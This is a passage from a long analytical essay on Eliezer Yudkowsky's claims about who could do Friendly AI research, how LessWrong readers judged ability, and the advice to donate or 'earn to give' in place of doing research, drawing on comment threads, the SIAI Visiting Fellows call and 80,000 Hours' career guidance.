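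If the guess is right and the programmer of 2005 has an IQ of 130, she can judge the level of a colleague at 140 fairly well, but colleagues at 150 and 170 look alike to her. She will probably underestimate how far above her the best researchers are. But the rule is about how she sees other people, not how intelligent a researcher needs to be, so she could be quite wrong about the gap and still be good enough for the work.

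The same goes for the chemist. Under the rule, if he wasn't good enough, he couldn't have seen what he lacked and would have protested. But he would also have protested if he was good enough. By Bayes's rule, his reply was therefore almost worthless as evidence about his ability. Yudkowsky needed some other reason for turning him away, and he may have had one, but he didn't give it.

The rule also makes it hard for people at lower levels to criticise the rankings. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* Yudkowsky invited readers to look at Norvig's or McCarthy's website and then at a typical AGI researcher's, and said they would sense the difference if they had reached a sufficient level. A reader who senses it confirms the ranking, but failing to sense it apparently shows only that the reader isn't qualified to judge.

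By Yudkowsky's rule, his judgments should be least reliable about people well above him, such as Jaynes, and more reliable about the chemist and the AGI researchers. But the rule covers only judgments of people above oneself, so a clever person may still misjudge people below him, especially when they think in an unfamiliar way. Ben Goertzel, who had led an AI project, made this objection in the comments. He suspected that Yudkowsky gave the highest rank to people who excelled at the kind of thinking he most valued. Goertzel argued that some scientists whom Yudkowsky considered mediocre might be excellent at another kind, and that nobody yet knew which kinds AGI would require.

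Herreshoff had said much the same about his own opinion of Conway. He wrote under the essay on Jaynes that mathematics was his strength, so mathematical ability was the highest kind of intelligence he could detect. He assured Yudkowsky that he was not inferior to Conway in every respect, and rated Yudkowsky's philosophical intuition far higher than Conway's.

Observers who had met the same person sometimes disagreed widely. One commenter had heard Jurvetson speak at a conference in 2007 and thought he seemed a nice man who didn't know much about his subject. Another, whom the others called Peter, mentioned a creationist friend whose thinking he rated close to his own. Michael Vassar had also met the friend, and replied that he was "not even close" to Peter's level. Goertzel asked Vassar whether by "level" he meant IQ, accomplishments or agreement with his own beliefs. Two disagreements are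 weak evidence, but they are the only cases in these threads where a second observer checked such a ranking, and both times that observer ranked the person much lower.

### Impressions and results

Hanson had a more basic objection to "Competent Elites", which was that Yudkowsky relied almost entirely on an intuitive sense that people were fast and "sparkly". Hanson said that successful people are good at giving each other that impression, and he wanted to know whether they were also more productive by some other measure. Another commenter added that inspiring confidence is a large part of a chief executive's job, so companies choose executives who seem intelligent.

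Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He had long considered Brooks's approach to AI dreadful, yet Brooks struck him as formidable in person. He couldn't explain why, since he remembered no striking idea from Brooks's talk. He could also easily imagine Jeff Skilling of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, sparkling in conversation without being of the first rank. A commenter gave a simpler reason to respect Brooks: he built robots that worked.

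Yudkowsky also mentioned in the comments that the men at the executives' gathering were noticeably taller than average, and said that unless height was correlated with intelligence, something besides competence must have helped them. Readers replied that the two are slightly correlated, at about 0.2. At that correlation, a man one standard deviation taller than average would be expected to score only three IQ points above average. So if the guests were tall enough for Yudkowsky to notice, most of their extra height was probably due to the advantage tall men have in looking like leaders.

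A reader asked Yudkowsky about Paul Graham, an investor and essayist who had described venture capitalists much less favorably. Yudkowsky said he trusted Graham and was surprised to have seen nothing of what Graham described. Someone else suggested that Graham had watched investors negotiate with company founders, while Yudkowsky had watched them talk at conferences. If so, both accounts could be accurate, and how well investors conversed would be a poor guide to how they behaved at work.

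Yudkowsky responded to Hanson's argument in the discussion of *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He agreed that he and the people who hire top researchers might be responding to the same superficial signs, but he thought some signs were impossible to fake. Omohundro couldn't have bluffed his way through the mathematics they discussed, and Jurvetson couldn't have produced a good biological counterargument without knowing biology well. Yudkowsky had also met socially awkward people who were mathematically gifted, and he didn't rank them low. He said he was trying to make gross distinctions, which was a different task from choosing among 20 almost equally qualified candidates. He would keep relying on his judgment until somebody offered a better standard.

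This is a reasonable defence of using impressions, but it only weakly supports the words "didn't have a hope". Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between Yudkowsky's impressions and real ability was 0.5. If an applicant seemed two standard deviations below the average applicant, the best estimate of his real ability would be one standard deviation below. He would still have about a one in eight chance of being better than the average applicant. An employer with many applicants could sensibly reject him on those odds, but the institute had few applicants.

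As a clear case, Yudkowsky asked his critics whether a creationist could really have the knowledge and intelligence to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone. Goertzel strongly agreed that one could. Another reader listed thinkers with religious views who had contributed to the theory of rationality, including Thomas Bayes, the economist Robert Aumann and the philosopher Saul Kripke. The list shows that people can reason superbly about one subject and apply different standards to another, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because religious belief is much broader than creationism and Bayes died a century before Darwin published. Rejecting evolution also counts against someone who hopes to explain how minds work more than most errors would, since evolution produced the only examples of minds.

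A commenter named Phil thought that intelligence was the wrong thing to rank. He worried most about confident people who forge ahead after reaching a wrong conclusion. He proposed multiplying a person's intelligence by their precision, the share of their answers that are good, and dividing the result by their own estimate of that precision. If two people are both right 80 per cent of the time, someone with an intelligence of 100 who knows how often she is right scores 100, while someone with an intelligence of 120 who believes he is always right scores 96. Readers soon noticed that people could raise their scores by underrating themselves. Phil admitted this, but said that underestimating one's precision was less dangerous than overestimating it by the same amount. His formula is crude, but his reason for valuing calibration was better than Yudkowsky's for valuing sparkle when a project cannot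 undo its mistakes.

### Fifty modest contributors or one genius

James Miller, another commenter, said that humanity had gained mostly from gradual improvements to existing products. For such work, he would prefer 50 people just smart enough to get a master's degree in chemistry to one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. He also suspected that AGI would arrive through small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. One reader replied that gradual improvement depends on breakthroughs. The large language models of the 2020s did grow out of commercial machine learning, including Google's, but there were important breakthroughs along the way.

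Carl Shulman asked whether Miller would be surprised by a 50-fold difference in productivity between the best mathematicians or programmers and those barely able to attempt the work. Even on ordinary corporate software, he said, some people are ten times as productive as others at many tasks, but managers hide the difference by giving each person the tasks where they are most useful. Miller suggested looking at salaries, and doubted that Google would pay Yudkowsky 50 times what it paid an average engineer. Vassar replied that pay is a poor guide to the value of research, because Einstein's work was worth little in the short term.

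Shulman also separated two claims. One is that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would do better than six geniuses. The other is that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses with their assistants. Miller answered that the chemist could contribute in either case, once he had learned to program. Another commenter was confident that six geniuses would beat 2,000 passable programmers in most fields, but would lose to four geniuses helped by 200 programmers.

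These last two judgments can't both be true if people's contributions add up. If six geniuses beat 2,000 programmers, one genius is worth more than 333 programmers, but if 200 programmers are worth more than the two missing geniuses, one genius is worth fewer than 100. The commenter's view makes sense only if programmers achieve much more when a genius directs them. In that case, every genius the institute hires makes ordinary helpers more valuable. But the geniuses must have work they can hand over, which Yudkowsky doubted for the core of a seed AI.

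The institute had no alternative to this volunteer, as was true for most of its vacancies, so it never really faced Miller's choice between 50 chemists and one genius.

Yudkowsky made his most important concession in reply to a commenter who mocked him for thinking he could tell from a few minutes' chat that someone could never contribute to AGI. "I didn't say 'can't contribute'", he wrote. He had said that "they couldn't have cracked it". This is a fair clarification for the heads of AGI projects, because they claimed they could solve the whole problem. It doesn't fit the chemist, who by Yudkowsky's own account was talking about finding someone to help, and Yudkowsky didn't explain why this man had no hope of doing that.

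Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, defended the AGI researchers on different grounds. Yudkowsky had used him as an example because, at twelve, Aaronson had tried to write a program that would pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Aaronson recalled that he had not really expected to succeed, but the attempt had taken only about a day and taught him some programming. He wondered whether AGI researchers who failed at their stated goal might similarly succeed at something else. Yudkowsky answered that people can also learn something by taking an alarm clock apart, and that they should not switch to a smaller goal when the real one looks out of reach. This is good advice for someone already committed to the problem, but Aaronson's point is more useful to a student deciding whether to try it, because the attempt would test her ability.

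### From the village idiot to Einstein

One reader thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself. In May 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model*, he had described a graph he often drew when lecturing on the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement he expected from a seed AI. In everyday life, he said, people imagine a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He then drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and plenty of room to the right for better minds. The reader did not see how there could be several important levels between a chemist and Conway if Einstein and the village idiot were so close together.

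Another commenter answered that small differences can have very large effects, which removes most of the conflict. Yudkowsky's graph was about the design of brains. All human brains have the same main parts, so the kind of design change that produced humans from apes might take a machine well past Einstein. But the difficulty of a task can fall within the range of human ability. A few centimetres of height are negligible on a scale that includes mountains, but they still decide who can reach a shelf. Yudkowsky could consistently believe that all humans are close together in intelligence and that only a few can achieve Friendly AI.

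The graph doesn't support that belief. He drew the positions by intuition, and the line has no units. One reader of the May essay pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so counting parts could put Einstein next to the mouse. The graph also doesn't show where Friendly AI belongs on the line, or whether the chemist is to the left of that point.

The reader who complained had also noticed a remark in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that an average human engineer is at least six levels above natural selection. Yudkowsky explained that he doubted an engineer could achieve in one year as much as evolution achieves in a billion, but a million years sounded about right. A million is ten to the sixth power, so each of these levels is a tenfold increase in speed. He added that he had used a different sort of level to compare himself with Jaynes. He never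 gave a measure for that sort, so nobody can work out how much more the person on the higher level should be expected to achieve.

### Einstein before he was famous

Yudkowsky had given readers very different advice in *Einstein's Superpowers*, published on 30 May 2008, four months before the essays on levels. He complained that people talk about Einstein as if he had been born with something magical, and he thought they were confusing social status with research potential. Geniuses, he wrote, are "rare, but not all that rare", and most of them never do anything important. He suspected this was because they lacked an important problem, a new way of attacking it and the persistence to work on it for years. He conceded that not everyone has the potential to be Einstein.

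Shortly before that, he had set readers a problem in the theory of causation that some of the greatest statisticians in history had failed to solve. He didn't really expect them to solve it, but he encouraged anyone who felt able to try, because he had given them "a tremendous amount of help" by asking exactly the right question and telling them that an answer existed (Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *On Really Trying*). If that helps as much as Yudkowsky thought, a person who can't find the right question may still be able to answer it, and a theorist of Friendly AI could have given less able colleagues work to do by publishing good questions.

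Although the May and September essays differ in tone, Yudkowsky treated high ability as necessary but not sufficient in both. In May he was addressing people who had the ability but were too awed by Einstein to use it, while in September he was describing people who he thought lacked it. A reader who didn't know which group she belonged to would have got opposite advice from the two essays and couldn't have known which to follow.

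The essays do conflict on recognising ability. In *Einstein's Superpowers* Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who had met Einstein before he published would have perceived "no aura of destiny" about him. In September he credited Brooks with a visible aura of competence and ranked whole groups by how they came across. He might have answered that people can recognise brilliance early but not greatness, since he also wrote that the young Einstein would have seemed like one more genius. But if choosing the right problem and persisting for years decide who succeeds among able people, an institute should look for those qualities, and nobody can observe persistence in a single meeting.

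One commenter objected that Einstein's good choices may have been part of his genius. Perhaps he was intelligent enough to pick the right problem, see the value of persisting and recover from wrong turns. If so, ability and judgment are not separate, and a test of quickness alone would miss much of what mattered.

Another commenter found the essay hard to reconcile with a notice Yudkowsky had once written for a research assistant. As the commenter remembered it, applicants needed general intelligence as rare as one in 100,000, though people at one in 1,000 could contribute money. Those figures correspond to IQ scores of about 164 and 146. Someone replied that one in 100,000 was not so rare, since there should be 70,000 such people in the world. The same person guessed that Einstein was one in a million or one in ten million, and that beyond this point other factors would decide who achieved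 more. Nobody in the exchange gave a reason for setting the requirement at one in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, about seven million people reach one in 1,000, and if the commenter remembered the notice correctly, 99 per cent of them did not qualify for the job and could only give money.

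## The advice to donate instead of doing research

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation of why most people should donate in a video Q&A with LessWrong readers. They began submitting questions on 11 November 2009, and he recorded his answers to the most popular ones on 11 December, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A volunteer later transcribed his answers in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*.

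One reader asked what people should do to help save the human race. Yudkowsky told them to find whatever they were best at. Someone best at "inventing new math" for AI should come and work for the institute, while someone best at investment banking should work on Wall Street and give the institute as much money as they could bear to. He also suggested options in between. People who knew the issues, could write papers at a reasonable speed and would accept a modest salary might help the institute publish in academia. Others could come for a month or so, with free room and board, to find out whether they could do the work.

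Critics have repeated the line about bankers without its context. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an article on a wiki that mocks him, quotes it without the cases in between or the economic argument that followed.

### Comparative advantage

That argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least, even if someone else does everything better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Yudkowsky applied this to donors. If a donor works at what she does best and gives her pay to the institute, it can employ a researcher with the money. The trade is efficient if her money buys more research than she could have done in the same hours, and he recommended it "as long as that's the case".

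Another reader had asked whether an intelligent person had only two legitimate occupations, working on the singularity or making money on Wall Street to give to causes like the institute. Yudkowsky said yes, with a few qualifications, and wondered why the reader had limited the question to intelligent people. One qualification was that a banker earning $500,000 a year would probably do more good by keeping $100,000 than by keeping $50,000, because other people would be more willing to copy a comfortable life. Eight bankers who kept the larger amount would together give $400,000 less, which one more banker living the same way would make up. He admitted that no actual donor gave anything like that share. A single donor giving $400,000 a year would have covered four-fifths of the institute's expenses, which GiveWell put at about $500,000 a year in early 2011.

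He also noticed that many supporters wanted to give something other than money. He thought this was partly because payment makes people think of markets instead of cooperation, so writing a cheque doesn't feel like helping. He said that, logically, an hour's pay should count for about as much as an hour of work. But he overlooked that an hour spent on the problem also teaches the volunteer something about it, which helps them become a researcher in a way that an hour working at a bank does not.

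### The claim that most people could not do the research

Comparative advantage doesn't depend on any minimum level of intelligence. Even a very good mathematician should donate if she can earn enough to employ two others as good as she is, and a mediocre one should do research if nobody else will.

In the same answer, Yudkowsky made the separate and stronger claim that "most of us can't work on that problem directly", and he counted himself lucky that he could. He pictured the final effort to save humanity, as a metaphor, as nine people in a basement with "a brain in a box", and thought that all other work served to support it. Elsewhere in the interview he gave a reason for the small number that was unrelated to intelligence. Anyone who understood how to build a powerful AI could build a careless one, so the people who understood it had to be few enough that none of them would defect. This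 is a reason to limit the size of the final team, but not a reason to think that a tenth trustworthy person would be unable to follow the work.

While readers were still collecting questions for the interview, one of them asked whether people of modest talents could contribute only by donating. Someone who worked with the institute replied that probably 60 per cent of Americans could donate without serious consequences for their way of life. Only 10 per cent, in this person's view, could reason well enough to identify the best broad category of causes, and 1 per cent could pick out the very best cause without a lot of luck. Almost nobody could do Friendly AI research, or even recognise the people who could. The reply gave no source for these estimates. It also listed raising funds, making contacts and volunteering seriously as other ways to help.

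Another participant doubted that so few people could do the research. He argued that there was no field yet, so a good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone. For example, working out how Friendly AI was connected to existing sciences required only expertise in one of those sciences and an understanding of the problem. He expected a dozen such steps to produce a curriculum for newcomers. Someone on the institute's side responded by inviting him to visit, because he might be able to contribute substantially himself. The invitation was generous, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost nobody could do the research.

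### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose the programmer of 2005 could live on her savings and do 0.3 times as much research as a strong full-time hire. If she keeps her job instead, her donations would pay half the cost of such a hire. If the institute can always fill the posts it has funded, her gift is worth 0.5, so she should donate. But if it can fill only one funded post in four, her gift is worth on average 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, and her own research is worth more than twice as much.

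| Share of funded posts the institute can fill | Value of her gift | Value of her research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.3 | Donate |
| Three in five | 0.3 | 0.3 | Equal |
| One in four | 0.125 | 0.3 | Research |
| One in fifty | 0.01 | 0.3 | Research |

The advice to donate therefore depends on whether money or people are scarce. Her ability also matters, but in the table the better choice changes even though her ability stays the same.

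If the institute can't fill a post, her money isn't completely wasted, because the institute can save it until the right person appears and fund the same research some years later. Yudkowsky called the period "crunch time" for the human species, so he could not treat such a delay as harmless. The institute could also spend the money on looking for people, which would make later gifts more useful.

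The cost of employing a researcher matters most when money is scarce, because the institute might otherwise have spent her salary on someone better. Hiring her displaces nobody if there are unfilled posts.

If Yudkowsky was right and nearly everybody's research is worth nothing, the value of her research falls from 0.3 to zero, and a donation of any value is better. But if the ability is that rare, the institute will also struggle to fill the posts her donation would fund. If it fills one post in fifty, her donation is worth only a hundredth of a strong hire. She could probably do far more good by helping to find people with the ability, through teaching, organising or writing for the public. The institute's supporter in the 2009 exchange partly recognised this, saying that it would be much easier to find people for the core work if more people did the easier things.

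In practice she would not know how good her research was. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 0.6 or nothing, and that her gift is worth 0.5 because the institute can fill every post. Her research is worth 0.3 on average, so she should donate if she has to choose immediately. If she can try research first, she will continue if it is worth 0.6 and donate if it is worth nothing, for an average of 0.55. This beats donating from the start even if she achieves nothing during the trial, as long as the trial takes less than about an eleventh of her career, which is more than two and a half years out of thirty. The month of free room and board that Yudkowsky mentioned was much shorter, so many people who would have been right to donate in the end should have taken it first.

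### Was the institute short of money or people?

The institute was plainly short of money in 2004. By the end of 2009, Yudkowsky was describing a shortage of people, at least for the work closest to his own. Asked what would happen if a meteorite killed him, he said that Marcello Herreshoff would be responsible for recognising a successor. He said he knew of no one else who could take over the project, "or I'd be working with them".

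He also thought that funding could grow too far beyond the number of people able to do the work. If Friendly AI became fashionable and the public spent billions of dollars on it, he expected the money to "go off a cliff" and probably produce the opposite of science. He said that few people can work well on a problem when they don't quickly find out whether they were wrong, and that prestigious people who were wrong would drown out the others. But he believed that the institute was a long way from having too much money, and that its new president, Michael Vassar, should be able to expand it usefully.

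In a LessWrong exchange about the expected value of supporting the institute, someone writing on its behalf said that, with continuing support, it could hire as many of the right programmers as it could find and fit into a research effort, and that it would certainly hire any such programmer right away. Taken literally, this means that no suitable programmer was waiting for a salary, so an extra donation would not have added one. The institute could not have kept such a promise without continuing support, so its existing donors could be essential even though one more would have made little difference.

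LessWrong readers still gave generously. At the end of 2010, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a software startup, offered to match donations up to a total of $125,000. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, one person reported giving $2,700, their entire bank balance, and later added $850, though they also had shares, a secure job and helpful relatives. Another had sent a cheque for $13,200, and a student who called himself poor gave $100. When the appeal had reached $8,500, a reader estimated that about $6,700 of it came from gifts mentioned in the discussion.

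The matching offer ended on 20 January 2011. In February, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked the institute's staff whether much more funding would lead to substantial expansion. They said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they liked to keep a small surplus in case they met great people to hire. They added that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right groundwork and team. Over the previous year they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

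Without Thiel, they would have struggled to meet expenses of $500,000, so the appeal may have been a sensible way to keep the institute going. But it was poor evidence that anyone should choose a career in order to donate to them. Research labour was also very cheap there. Anna Salamon earned about $36,000 a year, and three others received room, board and $1,500 a month. At those rates a programmer on a good salary could pay for a whole researcher, which made the case for donating look strong. But the donation would add a researcher only if the institute had someone it wanted and couldn't otherwise afford.

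The institute later tried to assemble an in-house team for preliminary research on Friendly AI. One of the people it approached wrote that the team never formed because the candidates declined for various reasons. His own reasons were mostly personal. A larger salary might have persuaded some of the others, but he didn't suggest that the institute had run out of money.

### "So You Want to Save the World"

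Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, repeated the advice around the start of 2012 in *So You Want to Save the World*. He wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers had to solve certain technical problems before machines became more intelligent than people. He thought most people could help most by donating to an organisation working on those problems, such as his own institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He added that a reader could do more good "as a philanthropic banker than as a charity worker or researcher". But he thought capable researchers might also be able to contribute directly, and he wrote the rest of the essay for them.

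This advice is hard to dispute for the general public, because most people are not mathematicians, computer scientists or philosophers. It is less obviously right for readers of LessWrong, many of whom could program or were studying mathematics. Muehlhauser didn't say how capable a researcher had to be, so these readers had trouble judging whether they were capable enough. Readers of the 2003 page, which also offered donating as the alternative, had the same problem.

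Muehlhauser's essay did list nearly thirty open questions they could test themselves on, about how to build a safe AI, what goals to give it and what strategy to follow. He expected that researchers could break each question into several smaller ones, often dozens. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that the central part of a seed AI could not be divided among programmers. The two views are compatible, because people can write separate papers on a theory long before anyone can divide up a program. If the theory can be divided, someone who could not solve the whole problem might still solve part of it.

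Several of the questions don't require special talent for AI theory. For example, Muehlhauser asked how well technological forecasting methods work, how governments might avoid an arms race, and how charities can raise more money for reducing such risks. An economist or a historian could have made progress on these. In such a list, "capable" can only mean capable of answering a particular question.

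Muehlhauser also left open whether ten years would produce more progress if research started immediately, or if the first seven years were spent raising funds and improving people's reasoning so that more and better researchers could be hired afterwards. He was confident that most readers should donate, but unsure how urgently the money was needed for research. That uncertainty mattered less to a donor than to a student deciding whether to prepare for research, since the answer determined whether anyone would want to hire her in three years or in ten.

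By October 2013, Yudkowsky put people before money when he described the strategy of the institute, by then renamed MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that the strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems "and find enough money to fund them". MIRI was holding research workshops to find such people.

### Advice from the organisation that received the money

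The institute stood to gain if readers followed this advice. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year in 2011, the highest salary its staff listed for GiveWell. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and anyone can check the reasoning about comparative advantage themselves. But the value of a gift depended heavily on whether it would lead to another researcher, which donors could not easily check and the institute knew much more about.

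A reader drew a similar distinction in the discussion of the matching appeal. He thought the usual view on LessWrong was that people should give their whole charity budget to the single most effective charity, so he was puzzled that anyone would give the institute a small part of theirs. When someone pointed out that the institute had a page on the value of small donations, he answered that he was sure it did, because almost every charity benefits when people split their donations, but he had been asking what was best for the donor.

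In the interview, Yudkowsky said there was nothing dirty about money or about earning it to give away. This answers people who find fundraising distasteful, but not people who suspect a conflict of interest. He also argued that humanity put ludicrously little effort into Friendly AI, so the next dollar or hour should go there instead of to art. Even if he was right, a donor had to decide whether this institute would use the money well.

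Karnofsky pressed the institute on this in 2011. He accepted many of its controversial premises but saw little sign that it had the right team. He said that people with rare insight and ability should be able to produce impressive publications, patents or commercial products, and that he would wait until they did. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves. They were more doubtful about patents and products, because knowledge useful for building AI in general could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Some people had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify giving. He rejected this as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an unimaginably large reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. The staff agreed and said they didn't use the argument themselves, though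 others might on their behalf.

The staff's answer on funding is the best evidence that they weren't simply trying to bring in money. Karnofsky could have recommended them to new donors, but they didn't ask him to. Muehlhauser's mention of a second organisation also counts slightly in their favour. The self-interest objection gives a donor good reason to ask an independent evaluator about the institute, but is weak evidence that anyone there gave the advice dishonestly.

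### Earning to give

The most prominent promoter of this kind of career was 80,000 Hours, which called it "earning to give". 80,000 Hours was a careers charity that began in Oxford in 2011 and took its name from the number of hours in a working life. It belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

Its early case relied partly on replaceability. If you turn down a job at a charity, someone nearly as good will probably take it, so by accepting it you add only the difference between your work and theirs. But whoever takes a bank job you turn down probably won't donate half of the salary. The argument works when plenty of good people apply for each charity job. When a charity can't fill its posts, nobody would replace you, so your work there adds its full value. The programmer's example depends on the same condition.

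The early movement did have more people than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, a co-founder of the group, recalled that in about 2012 a number of people were interested but none had much to give. The group's salaries started at about £15,000 a year.

Within a few years, AI safety had much more money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that Elon Musk had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so Musk's gift would have funded both for about five years.

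In December 2015, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* described some organisations in the field, especially those with strong academic connections, as "talent constrained", meaning that they found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise money. 80,000 Hours had spoken to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It warned that the change was recent and that money could become the scarcer resource again.

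Earning to give was becoming a minority choice in the movement generally. At a conference in about 2015, only 10 per cent of attendees had it as their long-term plan, fewer than the 15 per cent that one of the group's founders had suggested. People could also compare donating with working for an organisation more directly, by asking the organisation what size of donation it would value as much as having them on the staff. A well-paid programmer would have reason to keep her job if the answer was $20,000 a year, and to accept the post if it was $300,000. The question is awkward to ask, and the organisation might flatter the applicant or the donor, but its answer takes into account what it knows about the other candidates.

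Todd gave a reason why money cannot simply buy more good researchers. Biomedical scientists had told the group that the best people in a laboratory often produce far more than the others but have to be paid about the same. An unusually good researcher therefore adds much more than her salary. If she goes into banking instead and donates the equivalent of that salary, the laboratory will probably use it to hire a more ordinary scientist. This argument favours research mainly for people who are unusually good at it. Organisations that were short of talent couldn't find enough people they wanted, so they could reject an applicant and still leave the post empty. Donating might still be the best choice for that applicant, or she might do useful research elsewhere.

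By 2022 the group's emphasis had changed. Its profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working on it directly. The profile recommended technical and policy work, and listed earning to give among many "complementary roles", along with journalism and operations management. Ten years earlier, Muehlhauser had presented donating as the choice for most people and research as the exception.

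In 2026 the 80,000 Hours website still lists earning to give as a top career path, alongside journalism and founding new organisations, but in a separate group below the paths that focus on AI. Those include technical safety research, policy, security and advocacy. Todd also rewrote the organisation's careers book around AI and re-released it on 26 May 2026. He discussed this the same day on *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about choosing a career in AI.

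## How readers took the claims, 2009 to 2017

In December 2009, about a week before Yudkowsky recorded his answers to LessWrong readers, Anna Salamon invited the same readers to come and work with the institute. Several replied that they had long assumed it would have no use for them. They got this idea largely from the 2003 recruiting page, and some had read more into it than Yudkowsky had written.

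### The call for Visiting Fellows

In her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no pay. Fellows could research decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, or anthropic inference, the study of what people can conclude from the fact that they exist as observers. They could write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve, or how many of the goals it could easily acquire would be foreign to human values. Salamon also wanted people to edit a forecasting website called The Uncertain Future, improve the LessWrong wiki and make videos for the public.

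She asked for people who got things done, seriously tried to be rational and cared about reducing existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. She listed fourteen traits that would count in an applicant's favour, and told readers they didn't need all of them. The traits included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", management experience, legal training, web design and the ability to get mundane work done reliably. The last was any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help a fellow notice something the institute had missed.

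This list included the skills of the programmer of 2005, because Salamon wanted people who could write ordinary web applications quickly and well. The lack of a salary was more likely to stop the programmer than any standard of intelligence.

Salamon knew of talented people who had never contacted the institute because they doubted that they were "good enough". She told readers that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She urged them to write anyway and leave any rejection to the institute, which would lose far more by missing a capable applicant than by glancing at an extra application.

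On the recruiting page, Yudkowsky had relied on readers to judge correctly whether they were suitable. Salamon thought good applicants misjudged their own ability, so the institute should do the judging. Both policies could make sense, because they were for different jobs. Yudkowsky wanted people to build a program that might be impossible to correct, whereas Salamon described her research topics as "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". A fellow who wrote a bad conference paper would waste some of their colleagues' time but do little other harm.

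Invented numbers can illustrate the strength of her argument about staff time. Suppose a good fellow adds 100 hours of useful work, after subtracting the hours that colleagues spend on supervision. If an application takes fifteen minutes to read, inviting hesitant people is worthwhile as long as at least one in 400 becomes a good fellow. If each person takes two hours of correspondence, the figure is one in 50. The actual time was probably closer to two hours. Salamon apologised in the thread for leaving many of the emails unanswered, and someone who wrote on 10 January later asked there whether the message had arrived. But when she mentioned a count, she had received only 19 emails. At two hours each, they would have taken 38 hours, much less than the 100 hours one good fellow is assumed to add.

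### People who had doubted themselves

A software developer from Sweden, who had spent five weeks of holiday at the institute's summer programme that year, was among the first to reply. The developer had worried most about being less talented than the institute's staff and supporters. This turned out not to matter, though the developer still did not claim to be nearly as talented as most of the others. The developer worked on the website for the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, and on papers with the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. The developer credited a background in computing and the focus to keep going at a project, and most regretted having lurked for so long before getting in touch.

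By December the developer was back at the house and seemed to have found a programming job in the area, which would pay for some donations and make it easier to help with projects. The developer planned both to donate and to work on the problem, which people usually discussed as alternatives.

Another participant had doubted they could contribute but went to the summer programme anyway, and had returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. A third person, whose email had been caught by the spam filter, said they had spent a fair bit of time on it and had overcome the same diffidence Salamon had described.

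These accounts show that some people underestimated themselves, but it's unclear how often self-doubt was mistaken. People whom the institute turned down, or who visited and contributed little, had less reason to describe their experience in public.

Salamon's own standard is clearer from her reply to Yorick, an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school. He read quickly and remembered a lot but rarely understood the maths, and he wanted to know which skills to develop. Salamon asked him to email her and, for other readers, listed some skills in the thread, beginning with weighing evidence fairly despite strong emotions. She recommended learning maths, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, because they teach useful habits of thought, and added that a programmer could also make money. She also advised practice in dealing with people and keeping track of details.

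She set no minimum for intelligence, but she warned that someone who thought as badly as 95 per cent of the population could make things worse by acting on abstract conclusions about the distant future. That is still a severe standard, since only one person in twenty would meet it, but it concerns how people handle evidence, which she was telling readers to work on.

### What readers remembered of the recruiting page

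One reader did not blame the people who had stayed away. This reader had taken the recruiting page, or a document like it, to mean "only the cool kids can play with us". The reader could see a reason for the tone, since Yudkowsky, unlike most readers, constantly met people who thought they could easily solve Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky answered that the page covered only the final programming team. He added that applicants who wrote to him instead of Salamon would get his attention by mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad.

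He was right about the page, since its intended audience is clear from its title. But as another commenter pointed out, readers could easily conclude from the page that the institute only had a use for donors and programmers, though Yudkowsky had not said so.

Others in the thread had reached the same conclusion. One commenter said the page had discouraged them from thinking they could be useful, but people had since suggested otherwise, and they had applied that day. Another reader called the idea a "misconception" and said that they had shared it, as had almost everyone outside the institute they had discussed it with. That is one person's report about acquaintances, but it is the only comment about people who hadn't written in themselves. It is impossible to tell from the thread how common the misreading was among readers generally, because Salamon had just invited people who doubted themselves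 to respond.

Yudkowsky had asked for geniuses without defining the term, so readers supplied their own examples. The page always reminded one reader of Reid Barton, the first student to win four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the reader suspected that Barton was well above the minimum Yudkowsky had in mind. Anyone who used Barton as the standard would rule out almost every professional mathematician as well as themselves. Suspecting that the standard was too high didn't help much, because the reader had no other standard to use.

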